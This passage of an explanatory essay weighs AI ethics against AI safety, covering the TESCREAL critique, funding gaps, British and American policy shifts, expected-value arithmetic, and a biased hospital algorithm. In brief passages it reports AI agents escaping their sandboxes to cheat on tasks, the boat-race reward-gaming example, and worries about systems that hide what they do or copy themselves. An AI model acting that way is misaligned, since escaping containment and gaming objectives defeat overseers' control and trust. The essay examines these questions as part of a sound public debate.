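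Gebru and colleagues also rejected the pause letter's talk of "adapting" to AI, arguing that the race to build larger models is a choice companies make for profit. Müller and Spielkamp call the assumption that this race is inevitable technological determinism. Their criticism fits Hinton, who told CNN that he didn't think anyone could stop the progress. It is less fair to the letter, which called for a halt and pointed out that society had stopped other technologies, such as human cloning.

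### Whose future counts

The reply to the pause letter described the Future of Life Institute as "longtermist" and called longtermism a dangerous ideology. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the charge in a paper published in the journal First Monday. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines roughly as follows:

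- **Transhumanism** favours using technology to enhance people, for example with much longer lives.
- **Extropianism** and **cosmism**, which are nearly the same, look forward to settling space and creating posthuman minds.
- **Singularitarianism** expects superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- **Rationalism** is a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason.
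- **Effective altruism** is a community that uses reason and evidence to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism** holds that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument. They trace the bundle to eugenicists in the tradition of Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, from which the rest of the bundle descends. Gebru and Torres say that the bundle's members still share a preoccupation with IQ, discriminatory attitudes, and a belief that advanced AI will bring either utopia or apocalypse. They also say that billionaires who hold these views have paid for much of the race to build it. They think an "everything system" is inherently unsafe, because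 nobody can design adequate tests for a machine with no defined purpose, and they want researchers to build well-defined systems for particular tasks instead.

Many alignment researchers would accept the argument about testing, which doesn't depend on the history. The history is less useful for judging whether AI is dangerous, because an idea with shameful origins can still be true. Galton also invented the statistical idea of correlation, which people who measure discrimination use every day.

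Brennan objects that the seven TESCREAL movements don't form a unified group. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, yet both count as TESCREALists. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* defends the label by arguing that its members want nearly the same future, a posthuman paradise among the stars. Brennan accepts that they often share assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose the government. But the label is little help in understanding Hinton and Bengio, who became worried because of what digital networks could do.

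The more serious problem is arithmetic. Longtermists multiply the chance of a disaster by everything that it would destroy, including future lives. Suppose that the future could hold a million billion people, and that a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million (both figures are invented):

1,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 billion lives

By this calculation, the project does more good than saving 100 million people alive today. Anyone can make the project worth even more by assuming a larger future. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that present harms can never take priority under such a framework. They also object that it treats rights as quantities, when a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a violation of another's basic rights. They do accept that future people matter and that governments should protect them.

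This is a good objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on future people. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone alive now would be alarming. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and don't think the chance is tiny, so the disagreement is about facts. That is mostly right, since a longtermist who thinks the chance is one in a billion can ignore it, and anyone who thinks it is 10% has reason to be alarmed even if they don't accept longtermism. The objection about rights remains, but only against policies that sacrifice somebody's rights to reduce the risk, which licensing a laboratory doesn't do.

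It is fair to ask who gets to set priorities, whatever the answer to the factual question. Müller and Spielkamp give the example of a fellowship programme, funded by a philanthropy with roots in effective altruism, that placed a fellow with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show that any law changed as a result.

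Chowdhury says that people who fear AI takeover tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape other problems. That may be true of the best-known of them, but not of researchers generally. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, women and under-represented minorities were more likely than respondents overall to think that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

Torres is also worried about advanced AI. By Brennan's account, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which goes much further than the six months requested in the pause letter.

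### Speculation and measurement

Bias researchers can point to measurements. Gender Shades counted errors on real faces. Rolling Stone India describes how researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model, the words "the woman worked as", and it continued with "a prostitute". Chowdhury's team at Twitter used an experiment on nearly two million accounts to study which politicians the site's algorithm promoted. In Canada, it amplified Conservatives by 167% and Liberals by 43%. (After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company eliminated the team, so a measurement doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.)

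Müller and Spielkamp complain of "false precision" in estimates of the probability of human extinction, because a survey of AI scientists collects personal judgments rather than frequencies like those from repeated coin flips. They are right that the numbers are judgments, but an event that has never happened has no frequency. A government that leaves extinction out of its plans for that reason is treating the probability as zero. A range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty would be better than either a precise figure or none.

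Critics of speculation also make forecasts. Gebru told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that meaningful work on AI ethics includes "foresight about the future" and getting involved while people are still developing a product. For example, *Stochastic Parrots* warned about misleading machine-written text two years before ChatGPT, when few people used such models directly.

Predictions about bias required less extrapolation from the evidence than predictions about loss of control. GPT-2 already produced racist and sexist text, so it was reasonable to expect that larger models trained on similar text would do the same to more people. In 2023, the case for loss of control relied on toy examples such as the boat race and on a long theoretical argument. It was fair to call this case speculative, though it might still have been correct.

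The objection has since weakened more than the other three, because companies' agents have escaped their sandboxes and so shown at least some of the behaviour that alignment researchers predicted. But an agent that breaks out to cheat on a task is still far from one that could defeat every human effort to stop it, and the later steps remain theoretical.

One of Whittaker's objections in 2023 was that she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", but the alignment argument doesn't require them to be conscious. OpenAI's boat, for example, went round in circles without being conscious. She also said that people could still unplug the servers. That is true when someone notices the problem in time and is willing to act, but alignment researchers doubt that it will stay true of systems that can hide what they are doing or copy themselves elsewhere.

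Müller and Spielkamp speculate that human rights violations could erode democracy, and that countries with weakened institutions might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one caused by misaligned AI, and acknowledge that the idea needs more research. If they are right, even someone who cared only about human survival would have a reason to work on present harms.

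### The reply to Coxon and Hubinger

Critics raised several of these objections again after the warnings of September 2026. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect on 7 October, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a stir when Bostrom and others had made the same claims for years. He blamed journalists for assuming that people who build AI must know best what it will do, and quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

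Bender and Ball have a good point that training a language model doesn't qualify anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction. AI researchers have often been wrong even about their own field. But employees of AI companies may have seen models that nobody outside those companies has tested, so their testimony is useful even if their estimates of extinction risk are not.

Ball also thinks that technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. If they do, the warnings are sincere, and calling them a sales technique is misleading. The marketing charge fits Coxon especially poorly, since he resigned and accused his last two employers of gambling with people's lives.

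Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), arguing that the term "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. A claim that "AI" will kill everyone is vague when the term also covers face recognition and spam filters. But Hubinger's warning is easy to restate without the term, as a claim about models more capable than today's.

Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. A different framing might well have led reporters to ask harder questions about who was building these systems and who profited from them. But framing doesn't change whether companies can keep their agents under control, which outside researchers could test if the companies gave them access.

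## Does attention to long-term risk take attention from present harms?

Yoshua Bengio's critics at Mila were making the *distraction argument*, that focusing on long-term risk takes attention, money and political will from present harms. *Nature* made the same complaint in a June 2023 editorial, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Roytburg and Miller call the outcome that critics fear "deferred justice", in which society puts off fairness until someone has dealt with dangers that may never arrive.

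Time and money are limited, but what goes to long-term AI risk need not come from work on AI's present harms. A philanthropist who takes up AI safety may give less to malaria prevention, and a newspaper that runs a story about rogue AI may drop one about football. A scare about one danger of a technology can also make people more curious about its other dangers.

The argument is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it means making a comparison with a world that nobody can observe:

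loss to present harms = what they would have received if nobody had worried about long-term risk − what they did receive

Suppose, using invented figures, that annual funding for bias research grew from $50 million to $80 million while funding for AI safety grew much faster. If bias research would otherwise have reached $100 million, it lost $20 million. If it would have reached only $70 million, it gained $10 million from the general excitement about AI. The recorded funding would be the same in both cases. Growth in both fields therefore doesn't refute the distraction argument, and faster growth in safety doesn't confirm it.

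The argument also combines four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

| Claim about | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction come to care less about discrimination than similar people who don't |
| Research | People who would have studied bias study alignment instead |
| Money | Donors refuse or cut grants for work on present harms because they are paying for work on long-term risk |
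| Government | Agencies or legislatures drop work on present harms to make room for long-term risk |

### Public concern

Only the claim about the public has had a proper experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to select results that suit them.

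In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

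The extinction headlines had an effect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
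|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, out of 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years, out of 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen, out of 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, contrary to the distraction argument. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will appear significant by chance, so they adjusted their results. After the adjustment, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Of the five increases, only the one in February met the cutoff.

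The drop did not recur in June. Judging from the reported p-value, the June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points out of 10. However, the June sample was entirely American, so it can't rule out an effect among Britons, who made up half of the May sample.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming articles make ordinary people forget about bias and misinformation.

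The experiments are less informative about the effect of a year of such articles. All the participants, including the control group, had lived through the coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. If that coverage had already shifted people's concerns, the shift would be present in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

An editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page may leave out an investigation of a welfare algorithm to make room for it. Measuring the effect of that choice would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, not with people who read nothing.

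The results may not carry over to funders and legislators. A survey participant can rate both bias and extinction an 8, but a foundation with $10 million left, or a committee with two free afternoons before the recess, has less for one problem if it gives more to the other. The experiments did include tasks closer to a real choice, such as ranking outcomes and deciding whether to sign a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

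### Research

Roytburg and Miller, who found that the two communities seldom write papers together, also counted how much each one publishes. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms reduced these to 11,831, and a language model then threw out papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442:

| Type of paper | Number | Share |
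|---|---|---|
| Only safety terms | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Only ethics terms | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

The near-equal totals make it hard to argue that safety has driven ethics out of the academic conferences. But the totals combine six years, so they would look the same if ethics had led at the start and safety at the end. Roytburg and Miller also chart the yearly growth of the two fields, but the last year is incomplete because the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet available. As in the funding example, a count of papers can't show how many more ethics papers people would have written if alignment had stayed unfashionable.

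The totals also depend on which words count as safety terms. The safety list includes "explainability", "human feedback" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules), so the 2,874 safety papers are not all about long-term risk. For example, a paper about explaining to people why a bank refused them a loan could count as pure safety, though it has nothing to do with loss of control.

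In a test on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the search caught about 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers, apparently because ethics researchers use a wider vocabulary. The language model could remove papers that didn't belong, but it couldn't recover ones that the search had missed. Correcting for the misses gives a rough idea of the true totals:

- safety: 2,874 ÷ 0.907 ≈ 3,200
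- ethics: 2,959 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 3,700

The choice of conferences matters even more. FAccT and AIES, which specialise in ethics, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. Counting all of these papers under their conference's specialty leaves about 1,600 ethics papers and 2,800 safety papers from the general AI and language conferences. Ethics papers have remained about as numerous as safety papers partly because ethics has conferences of its own. The study also left out company reports and online preprints, where safety researchers publish a lot of their work.

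The best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. Roytburg and Miller treated each author as a point and drew a link between any two who had written a paper together. They call the share of links that join two authors of the same type *homophily*. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. Those two percentages imply that for every 100 links between the communities, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

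(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

The total is higher than either community's own figure because a link between the communities is counted in both of their figures but only once in the total. The separation is real, since about half of the links would have stayed within one community if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

The separation between the two communities is probably less complete than the headline figure suggests. The calculation has no category for authors who do both kinds of work, yet 51% of the authors in the network, all of whom had at least two papers in the sample, had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller must have excluded these people or assigned each of them to one side, and either choice makes the communities look more distinct.

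Another of their measures suggests that ethics research is itself scattered. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each community, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Ethics authors were thus slightly less likely to be connected to each other than to safety authors.

None of this measures diversion directly. High homophily could mean that safety recruited its own people and left ethics alone, or that ethics lost many of its potential recruits before they published anything. A better study would follow individuals, perhaps by taking everyone who published only on fairness in 2020 and 2021 and comparing how many had moved to safety by 2025 with how many had gone the other way. It would also need to ask doctoral students what they would otherwise have studied. Samuel Bowman's move from testing for stereotypes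 to alignment shows that such switches happen, but not how often.

### Money

The gap in philanthropic funding is much larger than the gap in papers. The biggest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the organization committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

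Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up what it can find about thirteen funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Nine others | about $62 million | about $338 million |
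| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

These figures are best guesses, and the total counts money twice when one funder gives through another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a fund for other global catastrophic risks.

Nobody seems to keep a similar list for work on present harms. The closest comparison is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar. The MacArthur Foundation, another member, announced in 2025 that the coalition would spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Manifund expects AI safety to receive about 19 times that in 2026. Even if a third of Manifund's total were double counting, AI safety would still receive about 12 times as much.

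The true gap for research on bias could be wider, because Humanity AI also funds work on education, the arts, jobs and democracy. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Humanity AI's first pooled grants, which included $500,000 each for DAIR (Timnit Gebru's institute) and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Coefficient Giving gave a single organisation, Resolution, a grant of $160 million, 320 times as much as DAIR received.

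However, the comparison leaves out governments, universities and companies, which fund a lot of research on both fairness and safety. Some of the "safety" money also goes to present harms. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience, for example, covers cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people.

A gap of this size gives people in AI ethics good reason to feel outspent, but it doesn't show that AI safety took money from their field. That depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. When it invests in AI companies, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of the companies' profits. If it hadn't spent money on alignment, it would more probably have funded mosquito nets or pandemic preparedness than audits of hiring software.

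The clearest sign of diversion would be a foundation moving money from work on discrimination to work on extinction risk. Ford and MacArthur did not do this, and two years after the extinction statement they joined a large new programme on AI's social effects. The OpenAI Foundation is more likely to face a direct trade-off, since its budget covers both AI resilience and civil society. By November 2026 it had not published the list of resilience grants it said in June it was finalising, so outsiders can't check whether it has made one.

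Money can also draw people away from a field without reducing its budget. Coefficient Giving pays for training programmes, mentoring and career advice that help people move into AI safety. If a computer science graduate would be equally happy studying fairness or alignment, but only alignment comes with a fellowship, ethics loses a potential researcher. This is probably the most plausible way for attention to long-term risk to hold back work on present harms. It is also the hardest to detect, because the graduate never worked in ethics and so isn't counted among the people who left.

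### Laws that cover both

Time on a summit's agenda is limited. Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had four round tables on risk. Three covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered AI's effects on society, including fairness. Critics could fairly say that present harms got a quarter of the time. But Britain called the summit because it was worried about advanced AI, and without that worry the round tables would probably not have taken place.

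Rules can cover both present harms and long-term risks more easily than agendas can, because a law can have as many chapters as lawmakers can agree on. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models and directed federal agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. The European Union's AI Act also covers both. The European Commission's 2021 draft, written before ChatGPT, concentrated on uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" and kept the rules on those uses in the final law of 2024.

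The pause letter may even have helped. In April 2023, some of the European legislators working on the Act answered it with their own letter. They found parts of the original alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention.

The text of a law doesn't show how much time legislators spent negotiating each part. In late 2023, the dispute over general-purpose models threatened the whole AI Act and took time that legislators could have spent improving the rules on police software. In November 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models were already in force, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. It cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, not long-term risk, though the delay may look like a decision to give present harms lower priority.

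### Britain removes bias from its institute's remit

In Britain, the government's worry about long-term risk from advanced AI led it to create the AI Safety Institute, a new team that could also look for bias in the most advanced models. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four priorities for the institute's tests: capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased output and systemic discrimination. At the launch, the government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

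That arrangement lasted about fifteen months. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, but neither statement fits the 2023 remit very well.

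The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with such harms.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) gave an answer in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination. He also cited the warning, in the report that Bengio chaired, that risks may come "from the models themselves", and wrote that Britain must not ignore them.

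The institute's remit therefore no longer covered bias but still covered loss of control. According to Manifund, the institute now has an Alignment Project with a pooled fund of over £27 million. This is roughly what the distraction argument predicts. Bias research lost its place in an institute that set out to test new models both before and after release, which a grant competition can't easily replace. The government still measured bias elsewhere, as in the National Physical Laboratory's tests of police face recognition from the same year.

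It is harder to attribute this to concern about long-term risk. Kyle sorted risks by whether they threatened security, not by whether they lay in the future. Fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms, got a new team. The exclusion of "freedom of speech" has no obvious connection with extinction, but it fits the politics of that month. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and Fortune (2025) reported Kyle's announcement alongside the Trump administration's calls for less caution. The press release also promised economic growth and announced an agreement with Anthropic.

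National security, growth and perhaps a wish to stay close to Washington therefore explain the decision better than fear of losing control does. Concern about long-term risk may still have made the decision easier. Kyle wrote that the institute would study "the most serious risks", and people who had spent two years hearing about extinction may have found it natural not to count discrimination among them.

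### The United States turns against both

If concern about long-term risk were pushing out work on fairness, one would expect it to gain when fairness lost. In the United States, both lost ground after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in February on plans for deep staff cuts at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. By April, as Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reports, the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners. These were the main decisions:

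| Date | Decision | Fairness and misinformation | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's executive order | Agencies lose their instructions on algorithmic discrimination | Companies lose the duty to report safety tests |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No mention of either in its new list of tasks | The focus moves to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons |
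| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | NIST must delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks | A new research programme on interpretability, control and robustness |

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". He did not seem to be putting extinction risk ahead of discrimination. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was blunter. FedScoop's *Kratsios* quotes him as saying that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST, and that the country "lost our way" when its safety institute ran tests for existential risk.

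The instruction to delete words from NIST's guide was aimed at fairness work. It was also partly symbolic, because the think tank CSET points out that the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation, so there was nothing on that subject to delete. Hostility to diversity programmes is enough to explain the instruction, and nobody in the administration defended it as a way to free up time for alignment.

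Alignment research did keep one advantage, which is that it was easier to describe as a military need than research on discrimination in hiring was. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) says that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It therefore asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead work on understanding and controlling models. An alignment researcher could apply for money for this work without mentioning extinction.

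This is a reason to expect a government that cares mainly about security to treat the two fields differently, even if it dislikes both. It also suggests that governments don't decide what to support mainly by whether a harm is present or future, since they pay attention to cyberattacks and fraud, which are happening now. Discrimination gets little attention when the people in power don't regard it as their problem or object to efforts to reduce it.

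Name changes are a poor guide to the work government scientists do. NIST still publishes face recognition error rates by demographic group. In May 2026 it dropped "Safety" from the title of its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations that help it develop tests, and said some of the earlier work would continue. One of the consortium's six new task groups restarts work on chemical and biological security. Another, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", works with the intelligence agencies' research arm, and the first problem on its list is misinformation.

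## How can present harms and long-term risk be balanced?

The British and American governments acted mostly for reasons of security and politics. A government or donor that cared about both present harms and long-term risk would still have to decide where to put its next million dollars or the next month of a regulator's time.

### Arguments for each priority

People who put long-term risk first usually argue that extinction would do more damage than any biased product could, and that it would be irreversible. Companies released better face-analysis software after Gender Shades, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone. Present harms can be permanent too, since an innocent man can't get back the months he spent in jail. Bristow and colleagues note that both communities seem to expect flaws built into AI now to be harder to remove later.

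Another argument is that one more researcher can make a large difference to a problem few people work on. This was a strong reason to study alignment in 2015, but it has weakened. Philanthropists expect to spend at least ten times as much on AI safety in 2026 as Humanity AI, the closest comparison, spends in a year on AI's social effects. A donor looking for neglected work could now reasonably choose bias. Safety may still be underfunded relative to what companies spend on making models more capable, and that is the comparison that matters if safety research has to keep up with those models.

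One argument for putting present harms first is that they are certain. Face searches have already led police to the wrong person, so nobody has to estimate the chance that this will happen. Another argument is justice. A company or police force owes something to the people it has already harmed, even if other problems are bigger.

Feedback may be the most practical reason to work on present harms. Raji and Buolamwini could retest the facial analysis products and see that error rates had fallen. Someone who slightly lowers the risk of extinction will never find out, because humanity would probably have survived anyway. Alignment researchers can measure smaller things, such as how often an agent breaks out of its sandbox, and they have had much more of this feedback since the summer of 2026. But they have to assume that fewer escapes now mean a lower chance of catastrophe later.

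### An expected-value calculation

One way to compare these priorities is by expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,200 lives on average:

8,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,200

If it lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves about 8.

Suppose that spending a sum of money on better medical software would certainly save 100 lives, and that the same money could instead fund a project to reduce the risk of human extinction. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the extinction project would save 82 times as many lives in expectation if it reduced the risk by one in a million, but only about one-twelfth as many if it reduced the risk by one in a billion. The two projects are equal when the reduction is 100 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about one in 82 million.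 Nobody knows how to tell whether a research grant reduces the risk by more or less than that.

The reduction is itself the product of two uncertain numbers:

reduction in risk = chance of extinction without the project × share of that chance the project removes

| Chance of extinction without the project | Share the project removes | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
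| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Public arguments, like the one over Hinton's 10–20% estimate, are about the first column. Häggström also considers whether existential risk is real to be the central issue. If the risk is a "ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker called it, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, and if it is real, alignment research is essential. But in the table, lowering the first column from 10% to 1% doesn't change which project is better, while changing the second column does. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether a particular project would reduce it.

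Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the highest estimate dominates the result, as it did with Bengio's formula. For example, the average of 8,200 lives and 8 lives is about 4,100.

A safety project could also do harm, for instance if a method for controlling models makes them more useful and so speeds up their development. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a project lowers the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount:

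(0.6 × 8,200) − (0.4 × 8,200) = 1,640

The calculation is therefore useful mainly against extreme positions. A society that thinks there is even a 1% chance of extinction can't justify spending nothing on preventing it. But the same reasoning can't show that a particular alignment grant is better than an audit of hospital software.

### Fairness

Expected-value calculations that count lives saved miss most of the harm from algorithmic bias, because most of it doesn't kill anyone. Including a wrongful arrest or a lost job would require deciding what fraction of a life it is worth. These calculations also ignore who benefits, so saving 100 people counts the same whether they have always had good medical care or never had it.

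Someone who thinks this is wrong could give extra weight to people who are already badly off. Suppose that the 100 people whom better software would save are disadvantaged, and that each of their lives counts ten times. The software project is then worth 1,000 lives, and the extinction project has to lower the risk of extinction by one in 8.2 million to match it. This changes the threshold only tenfold, while the two estimates of the extinction project's effect differ by a factor of a thousand. Extinction would also kill disadvantaged people, so some of the lives the extinction project could save should get extra weight too.

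No weighting of present harms and long-term risk will satisfy someone who thinks justice can't be weighed against other goods. On that view, a hospital that gives some patients worse care because of their race owes them a remedy, whatever else the money could buy. This view is persuasive, but it also makes the conflict smaller than it looks, because the obligation falls on the hospital and its software supplier, who can't meet it by donating to alignment research. A philanthropist who has harmed nobody has more freedom to choose between the two causes.

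### What changes if the danger is near

The calculation counts only people alive today. Longtermists would add future generations, but anyone who expects the danger soon can do without them.

A severe test is to give future lives less weight than present ones, as many governments do with future benefits. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a life saved in *t* years counts as 1 ÷ 1.05ᵗ of a life saved now. It is an odd way to treat lives, and many philosophers reject it, but it is about as far from longtermism as one can get. For the project that saves 8,200 lives on average:

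| When extinction would otherwise happen | Value today |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | about 5,000 lives |
| In 100 years | about 62 lives |

The project is worth less than saving 100 lives now if the danger is a century away, and far more if it is ten years away. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe ten years from now are already alive, so someone who shares Bengio's timeline has reason to worry for the sake of people they know.

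A short timeline also leaves less time for the work to succeed. A fellowship that trains new alignment researchers for six years will do little about a danger that arrives in five. So a shorter timeline raises the value of preventing extinction but can reduce how much of the risk a slow project removes. It favours quick measures, such as tests of existing models, over slower ones.

### A biased algorithm with the wrong goal

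A project can sometimes help with both present harms and long-term risk, a possibility left out so far. A US health-care algorithm shows how this can happen.

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see what data went in, what the algorithm predicted and what later happened to the patients. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

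The software gave each patient a risk score. It automatically selected the top 3% for the programme and referred anyone above the 55th percentile to a doctor, who decided whether the patient would benefit. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients with the same score had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

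The algorithm didn't use race, and it was good at the task its developers had set, predicting how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the hospital wanted to know who needed care. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so predicting cost accurately meant underestimating Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

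This is the same fault as in the boat race, with cost as the proxy instead of points. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes it as a misalignment between target and proxy rather than "model bias in the conventional sense", and argues that the software would have passed a conventional validity test. But the result was still racial bias, because the error affected Black patients more. Both descriptions of the fault are useful, since the figures by race revealed that something was wrong and the idea of a bad proxy explained why.

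Obermeyer and colleagues then tested what would happen if the target were closer to medical need:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of automatically selected patients, in a simulation that removed the gap in health | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Black share of the top 3%, when a new model predicted chronic illnesses instead of cost | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Extra chronic illnesses among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores, in national data | 48,772 | 7,758 |

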